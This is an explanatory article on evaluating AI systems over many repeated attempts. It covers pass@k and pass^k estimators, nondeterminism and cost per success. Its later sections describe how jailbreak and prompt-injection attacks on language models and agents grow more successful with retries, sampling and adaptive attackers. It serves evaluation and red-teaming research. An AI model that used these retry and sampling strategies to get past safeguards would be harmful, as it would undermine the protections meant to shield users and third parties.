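# Evaluating AI systems over many repeated attempts

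## Attempts, budgets and what is counted

Repeated-attempt evaluation means giving an AI system the same task many times and recording how often each outcome occurs. Evaluators do this because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond differently each time to an identical request. A single try shows only one possible response and may well miss the one that matters most, such as a correct solution that the model finds one time in fifty, or a harmful answer that it gives one time in ten thousand. Much of the method comes from research on code generation, which tested whether a model could write a working program if it had several tries. Researchers have since applied it to customer service, safety testing and computer security.

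Many published scores still rest on a single attempt per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve AI system configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The score of an unchanged system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten passes. An improvement of two or three points reported from a single pass may therefore be due to chance.

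Suppose a model, given a particular request, does something harmful once in every 10,000 attempts on average. The per-attempt probability of failure, p, is then 1 in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
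| 1 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

A company that makes 100 attempts before release will almost certainly see nothing wrong. If its customers then send the same request 10,000 times, the failure will more likely than not occur. (One might expect 10,000 attempts to make it certain. The average number of failures in 10,000 attempts is indeed one, but some batches of that size contain two or three, and so about 37% of them contain none.)

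### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This random selection, called sampling, is the first source of variation.

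A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have 75% and 25% at temperature 2, and about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

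A model run at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but in practice it usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

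The answers differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, 0.1 plus 10^20 minus 10^20 comes to 0 if the machine does the addition first, and to 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. How busy the server is can therefore determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched, but in their speed test the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

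Small differences grow when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. An early choice of words affects which command the agent runs, and the result of that command becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one model on the same bug, both at temperature 0. The runs were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in phrasing. In one run, the agent went on to search a single file and put its fix in the wrong place; in the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. For one of their agents, the median point of first difference was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. The lower temperature delayed the split but did not prevent it or make the scores steadier.

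The surroundings vary too. In some tests the agent talks to a simulated customer, which is itself a language model and words its complaint differently each time. In others the score depends partly on the machine the agent runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the results of running one of the company's Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different allowances of memory and processing power. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the tightest allowance and no limit at all. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly stopped crashes, and most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level the test became easier in effect, because the agent could use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, to solve tasks it could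 not solve before. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores changed with the time of day, though they have not measured this.

The table above assumes that attempts are independent, which these shared conditions may make untrue. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each response as an independent trial but warns that this is an approximation, because responses from the same service may share conditions and error estimates may then be too optimistic. In an extreme case, the 1-in-10,000 failure might depend entirely on a server condition that holds on one day in 10,000. A tester who makes all 10,000 attempts on the same afternoon would then have a 1-in-10,000 chance of seeing the failure instead of a 63% chance. Spreading attempts over several times of day and several days is an easy partial remedy,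 which Anthropic recommends for public coding tests.

### Attempts, scorers and budgets

An attempt is one complete try at a task, from a fresh start to a final answer or a stop. An agent that runs a program, sees an error message and corrects the program is still on its first attempt. If it carried its notes over to a second try, its chance of success would differ from the first try's, and the formulas in this field would no longer apply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial", and other writers say "run", "sample" or "rollout".

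A model makes each attempt through a harness, or scaffold, the software that feeds it tool results and carries out its commands. The harness can matter as much as the model. Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the SWE-Bench-Verified tasks in one of the two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used and about 35% in the other.

A scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt counts as a success or a failure. Every probability in this field therefore depends on what the scorer counts. In Broadwater's safety tests, a failure is any response that the judging model does not label safe and coherent, so the failure rate includes gibberish as well as harmful text and is not a rate of harmful answers alone.

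An attempt budget is the number of attempts that an evaluator, user or attacker may make. A token budget is the amount of text that a model may process and produce before the evaluator stops it. A success rate means little without the token budget, because an agent stopped after 100 steps may fail at a task it would have finished in 300.

### Can it ever happen? pass@k

A programmer who can test each candidate program needs only one that works, and an attacker may need only one harmful answer. When one success is enough, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. "Success" means only that the counted event occurred, so the 1% and 63% in the running example are pass@100 and pass@10,000 for the harmful act. For harmful requests, evaluators report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts gets a harmful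 result.

The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them.

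If p were known, pass@k for a single problem would simply be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice the evaluator knows only that c attempts out of n succeeded. One could make exactly k attempts and note whether any of them worked, but that gives a bare yes or no for each problem and a noisy average. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts than they needed (n = 200, for values of k up to 100) and worked out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of those groups consist entirely of failures. The estimate is therefore

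pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and for a whole benchmark the evaluator averages it over the problems.

If 3 of 100 attempts succeed and k = 10, a random group of ten attempts contains none of the successes with probability (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98). This is because the first success must fall among the 90 attempts outside the group, the second among the remaining 89, and the third among the remaining 88. The product is 72.7%, so pass@10 is 27.3%.

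The quicker estimate 1 − 0.97^10 = 26.3%, which uses the observed success rate of 3% directly, is biased downward, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment falls below the true value. The formula is equivalent to drawing the ten attempts from the pool with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn twice, and ten draws contain less variety than ten real attempts would. The bias also follows from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because the curve flattens as p rises, overestimating p raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

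For example, suppose p is one half and the evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. Neither attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, and both formulas then give 0%. Both attempts succeed another quarter of the time, and both formulas give 100%. In the remaining half of cases, one attempt succeeds, so the naive formula gives 75% and the group-counting formula gives 100%. On average, the naive formula gives 62.5% and the group-counting formula gives exactly 75%.

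The proof that this always works is short. The number of successes c follows the binomial distribution, so the average value of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the sum, over every possible number of successes i, of

[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i).

The three counting terms combine into C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves the binomial probabilities for n − k attempts, which add up to one, so the result is (1 − p)^k, the true chance that k attempts all fail. This works because any k attempts picked from a larger independent set are also independent and have the same chance of success. Averaging over all the possible picks reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

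The bias matters most when people compare results. The naive figure rises with n, so if one laboratory tested a model with 20 attempts per problem and another tested the same model with 200, they would tend to publish different numbers.

However, an estimator can be correct on average and still be wrong in every individual experiment. In the earlier example of a failure with probability 1 in 10,000, the true pass@10 is 0.1%. If an evaluator makes 100 attempts, no failure appears in 99% of such experiments, and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others, exactly one failure appears, and the estimate is 10%. The formula also requires that k be no larger than n, so it cannot estimate pass@10,000 from 100 attempts.

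The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at temperature 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts and only one has to work. This suggests that a tester who wants to know whether a behaviour is possible should not rely on low-temperature runs, while one who wants to know how often it occurs in daily use should match the deployed product's settings.

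### Does it always work? pass^k

A shop that puts an agent on its returns desk, by contrast, needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task with success probability p, it is p^k. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. By the same argument about groups, the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

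Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If an attempt counts as a success when the 1-in-10,000 failure does not occur, pass^100 is 99.0% and pass^10,000 is 36.8%, as shown in the right-hand column of the table.

In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. After each conversation, the scorer checks whether the company's database matches the one correct final state. Yao and colleagues tested gpt-4o, then among OpenAI's strongest models, on 115 retail tasks. It succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was under 25%.

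If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%. The measured value is far higher because the agent handled some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, rather than raise the benchmark's average score to the power k. Assuming that all tasks are equally hard makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%.

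An average of 90% can describe two very different agents. One succeeds nine times in ten on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The second has a pass^8 of 90% and is much easier to work with, since its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with an outcome consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that always goes the same way scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent therefore scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The group, at Princeton University, applied this and other reliability measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved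 only slightly.

### What does one success cost?

Neither measure includes cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for a third measure, expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular, a security company that tests what AI models can do in computer attacks, objects that a success rate of 1% sounds like inability. If each attempt costs $1, a success costs $100 on average, which many criminals can afford.

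If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is the average price of an attempt divided by p. Spending that amount does not guarantee success. In the 1% case, an attacker who stops at $100 has a 63% chance of succeeding, and would need about $300 for a 95% chance. For the 1-in-10,000 failure, the expected cost is $10,000 at $1 an attempt and $100 at one cent.

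Ranking models by cost per success can reverse a ranking by success rate. If a strong model breaks into a test system in 20% of attempts at $50 each, and a weak model does so in 2% of attempts at $1 each, a success costs $250 with the strong model and $50 with the weak one. For an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts, the weak model is arguably the greater threat. Irregular's measurements show a similar reversal between two challenges given to the same model. One, about a misused encryption scheme, had a success rate of 1.7% at $3.81 an attempt, or $224 per success. The other, which involved moving through a network, had a higher success rate of 4.16% but cost $40.18 an attempt, or $965 per success.

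Those prices depend heavily on when the evaluator ends an attempt. A successful attempt at the network challenge cost only $7.15, because the agent stopped when it reached its goal, while failed attempts ran on to a limit of 1,000 steps. An attacker who could tell when an attempt was hopeless might pay much less than $965, but an earlier cut-off would also lose some of the slower successes, so the saving is hard to predict. The estimate is also unreliable when successes are few, since going from one success to two halves it.

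If no attempt succeeds, the figure is undefined. Irregular suggests reporting how much the evaluator spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Prices for AI services change, so token counts stay comparable for longer than dollar amounts.

The measure best suits attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing. Irregular concedes that the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the cost when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes the way in, as it may for a state agency attacking one well-guarded system. Pass@k with a small k is a better guide for that attacker.

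### Serial and parallel budgets

All three measures count attempts of a fixed size. An evaluator with more compute can make more attempts or make each one longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether later computation depends on earlier computation (serial, or sequential, compute) or the computations run independently (parallel compute).

If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each attempt, running 10,000 parallel attempts instead of 100 raises the chance of seeing it from 1% to 63% without changing the per-attempt probability. Giving one attempt a hundred times as many tokens may raise that probability, because the agent has time to reach situations that a short run never gets to, or may leave it unchanged. No formula predicts which will happen, so the evaluator has to measure it.

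When the scorer gives a graded mark instead of a pass or a fail, the benefit of parallel attempts is measured by the expected best score among N attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, estimate it by averaging over groups of attempts, as with pass@k. Five attempts that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 have an expected best of 5.4 for one attempt, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. The gain comes from the spread between attempts, and it shrinks quickly as attempts are added. On the 12 long tasks in their study, 50 independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Returns also diminish with pass-or-fail scoring, where a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts needs about ten times as many attempts as one that it solves once in 100.

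Longer attempts also have limits. On one of those tasks, Wang and colleagues let agents work for 12 hours instead of 6, and the average score rose from 52.0 to 52.7. Doubling the length halves the number of attempts the same money buys, and they calculated that the average would have had to rise by about 3.4 points to make up for that. This result comes from a single task and a fairly small model, so it doesn't establish that long runs are wasted in general. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that the best way to spend a fixed budget probably differs between tasks.

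Anyone who wants to use the result of parallel attempts must also find a good attempt among the bad ones. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Making several attempts raised pass@k, but the agents often failed to pick out their own correct answers, a shortfall that the group calls the verification gap. The Codex paper had already reported something similar. With 100 attempts per problem, an improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the automatic tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when the chosen program was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. A high pass@k therefore overstates what a user without a scorer will get. It need not overstate the risk from a harmful action, such as an agent deleting a customer's database,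 because the damage occurs whether or not anyone selects that attempt.

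## How attack success grows with the number of tries

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can usually send it again. If the model eventually gives an answer that its developer trained it to refuse, researchers call the result a jailbreak. They measure the effect of persistence with ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts. Evaluators can seldom make as many attempts as a determined attacker, so they test with small numbers of attempts and estimate ASR@N for larger ones, which requires knowing how ASR@N grows with N.

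If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This chance decays exponentially with k because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p.

A test set contains many requests, some much harder to break than others. The easy ones break within a few attempts. The rest are mostly hard, so the next hundred attempts break a smaller fraction of them than the last hundred did, and the curve of average success flattens.

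### From one request to many

Suppose the probability that an attempt succeeds varies across requests and follows a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and its average is α/(α + β). For a given average, a smaller α means that more requests have a success probability close to zero.

The share of requests unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1. The integral is therefore that of another Beta density, and its value is known:

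share unbroken = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

Here B is the beta function, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Since Γ(x + α) / Γ(x) grows like x^α, the last bracket approaches k^(−α) when k is large. The share of unbroken requests therefore falls roughly as a power law, k^(−α), and making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by roughly 10^(−α).

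The same result follows from the requests that remain unbroken. After k failed attempts on each, their per-attempt success probabilities follow Beta(α, β + k), which has a mean of α/(α + β + k). When k is large, the next attempt breaks about α/k of them. This fraction shrinks as k grows, whereas under exponential decay it would stay constant.

For Beta(1, 99), which has an average of 1%, the formula reduces to 99/(99 + k). The average probability among the remaining requests drops from 1% to 0.5% after 100 failures and to 0.09% after 1,000. The table compares ASR for this distribution, for a set in which every request has a probability of exactly 1%, and for a more uneven set with the same average.

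| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.4, 39.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% | 73% |
| 10,000 | almost exactly 100% | 99% | 89% |

A test with one attempt per request could not tell these three sets apart. The power law approximation is accurate only when k is well above β. For Beta(1, 99), it puts the unbroken share at 99/k. After 1,000 attempts that gives 9.9%, close to the exact 9.0%, but after 100 attempts it gives 99%, when the exact figure is 49.7%.

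### Ten thousand attempts per request

Researchers saw the power law in data before they had explained it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested leading models of the time on 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They sent randomly altered versions of each request until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. A scoring model flagged answers as harmful, and the researchers reviewed those by hand.

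Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With randomly altered versions, the attack success rate (ASR) was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000 attempts, and 50% in a run limited to 100 attempts, which cost $9. On three of the models, 500 attempts with random alterations produced an ASR 3.5 to 22 times that of 500 attempts with the unaltered request.

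On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of requests still unbroken fell from 59% to 22% as the number of attempts grew a hundredfold, a power law with an exponent of only about 0.2. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b) to each model, where ASR is the attack success rate and N is the number of attempts. (When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the unbroken share.) Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text requests. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest ASR, and underestimating ASR is the worse error in a safety estimate.

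Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They separately plotted each request from these jailbreak results and each problem from *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Each followed the exponential curve, although the averages followed power laws. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of per-attempt probabilities behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. For a Beta distribution, b therefore equals α. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent, so the long-run growth of ASR depends entirely on the hardest requests.

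This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception, with an attack success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every request in the set succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so the average wasn't slowed by requests that almost never succeed.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast attack success with a method that accounts for requests on which no attempt succeeded. If attacks on a request succeed once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will usually show no success, just as they would if attacks never succeeded. An evaluator can't measure the success probability of such a request, but can count the requests with no successes and choose a distribution that puts the right share of requests below 1 in 100. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the ASR curve. Line fitting would have needed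 roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to match it.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta model into a forecasting procedure called SABER. The evaluator makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. A maximum-likelihood fit then finds the α and β under which those counts are most probable. It takes account of the fact that a count from few attempts is a noisy guide to the underlying probability. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the measured ASR@n:

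ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. That leaves 16% unbroken, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is 84%. The formula no longer includes β, which helps when β is poorly estimated.

When there are few attempts or β is large, the formula can be corrected by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N. For Beta(1, 99), the simple formula uses the 50% measured at 100 attempts to predict 95% at 1,000, while the corrected formula gives the true value of 91%. Feng and colleagues report that α is often below 1 and β below 2 in practice, in which case the simple formula is accurate to about one percentage point from 20 attempts upwards.

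They tested the procedure on the 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two scorers. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an error of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because it gives a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts a zero chance of success on later ones.

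In five of the twelve combinations, ASR@1000 was above 98%, which left little room for error. Over the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for SABER and 17.2 for the alternative. SABER's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Accuracy fell slightly with less data. The average error was 1.3 points with 200 attempts per request and 2.3 with 50. Cutting the set from 159 requests to 40 raised the error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

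The procedure can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. Based on 200 attempts per request, it forecast that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows more slowly when α is smaller, because the unbroken share falls more slowly, but they write that a small α makes risk grow quickly.

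Their most useful result for anyone choosing an attack to test with is that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. A language model trained to write attacks had a higher ASR@1 against GPT-4.1-mini than the random alterations of Hughes and colleagues. By 15 attempts the random alterations were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. An evaluator who compared the two only on single attempts would have chosen the one that is weaker over many attempts.

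### Does the growth turn exponential?

A power law requires some requests to be almost unbreakable. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an attack is strong enough to remove them. Their theorem concerns the highest probability of a safe answer that any request in the population approaches, which they write as e^(−μ). For large k, the unbroken share is then proportional to

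e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where ν depends on how many requests lie near that upper limit. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum chance of 0.5% per attempt, for example, no more than 0.7% of requests can be unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

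A group at Harvard's Kempner Institute compared models with and without adversarial text added to the requests. Without it, the attack success rate grew as a power law in the number of tries. With it, growth changed to a much faster exponential form on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, but stayed close to a power law on a stronger model that the group calls GPT-Turbo-4.5.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential form may come from the size of the test set. The average over a finite set is a sum of exponentials, one per request. Once attacks on all the other requests have succeeded, only the hardest request's curve is left, and it is exponential whatever the wider population. In a sample of 100 requests from Beta(1, 99), each attempt on the hardest has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the curve would become exponential at around 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 requests,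 this would happen at around 100,000 attempts.

To test this, Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on small open models from the Qwen family, then recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. The change of shape came later in larger subsets, as the argument predicts. This doesn't rule out a real minimum probability under strong attack. But a strong attack also raises the probability of the hardest request in the set, which would make the change come earlier, as Halder and colleagues observed. Testing the same attack on many more requests should distinguish the two explanations, because a change caused by a real minimum would still come after the same number of attempts.

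Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In the Qwen data the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. A rising exponent would make a power law fitted to early attempts predict too little success later, which may be why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the weaker models. Biroli replaced the Beta distribution with one that has fewer requests near zero. Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000, this version was typically wrong about the unbroken share by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta version was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. (These shares depend on the scorer. A human audit found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main scorer were harmful, though the new version also did better with a stricter one.)

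On the smaller model, the two versions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only when fewer than one request in 1,000 had resisted every attempt. The Beta model therefore seems good enough for forecasting ten times beyond the data, but a forecast a hundred times beyond is much less reliable.

### Better prompts or more samples

An attacker with a fixed amount of compute can use it to improve a prompt's wording or to sample more answers to the current prompt. Many published attacks use nearly all of it to improve the wording. They refine a prompt over hundreds of steps and then test it by sampling a single answer, usually at temperature 0.

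Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested how best to divide an attack's compute between refining the prompt and sampling answers. They ran five attack methods against four small open models on 100 HarmBench requests, and saved every intermediate prompt with many sampled answers to each, so they could compare different splits without rerunning the attacks. One refinement step used between 35 and 392 times as much compute as sampling one 256-token answer. Moving compute from refinement to sampling raised ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute, or reached the same ASR with as little as a hundredth of the compute. Sampling 100 to 200 answers matched the standard attacks with the least compute, and higher ASR targets required more samples.

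Refinement often helped less than the resources it used would suggest. Only one of the five methods clearly improved its prompts as it ran, and a second did so to a lesser extent. Even the most effective method mainly reduced refusals. When the model did not refuse, its answers were about as likely to be seriously harmful at the end as at the start.

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of answers. Under one attack, the attack success rate with a single answer was 20% for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Buyers who chose Gemma based on the single-answer result would have picked the model that was more vulnerable to repeated use. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best way to divide a budget may differ when attacking a large commercial model.

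### Hostile instructions hidden in an agent's reading

The harmful requests discussed so far came from the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The attacker can often retry easily by sending another email.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test of repeated attacks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, files, banking and travel bookings. In every scenario the agent had a legitimate task and came across hidden instructions to do something else. The staff chose five attack goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and tried each attack 25 times.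 The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The rate reached only 80%, which means some attacks hardly ever worked. As with jailbreaks, the average combines attacks with different success rates.

Developers have since begun to publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan succeeded against this 2025 model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so the measured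 rate is slightly lower than expected at ten attempts and much lower at 100.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attack success depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a coding agent never succeeded in 200 attempts. Attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded in 17.8% of cases on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

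Newer models resist attacks much better. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and the rate at 15 attempts is a poor guide to the rate at 200, judging by the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

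### Attackers who learn from failure

Every formula above assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. An attacker who reads the refusal and changes tactics breaks that assumption. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 5% of its current value after each failure. This attacker has about an 88% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 39% for one whose chance stays at 1%. Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks from the model.

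In CAISI's experiment, the strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time in the workplace setting. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks specifically for the model being tested, and kept the rest for the final test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks held back. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, so they did not merely exploit details of the tasks used to develop them.

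Old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, covering 7,826 harmful goals, against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five scoring models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from methods that adapted over several rounds.

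CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. This alone doesn't rank the models or give an ASR for a particular number of attempts, because the attempts covered many scenarios and the participants learned as they went. But the number of successes differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, though the reverse was seldom true.

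Evaluators should report independent retries and adaptive attacks separately. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card does this, with separate sections for an external benchmark and for tests against "adaptive attackers". Evaluators should also check that an adaptive attack really adapts. Most of the attack methods that Beyer and colleagues tested did little to improve their prompts, so part of the methods' success must have come from the extra attempts alone.

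### Comparing rates from different budgets

Published success rates often look comparable when they are not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. The study scored the new attack on the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, but the established attack on only one answer. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap does not show that the new attack is better.

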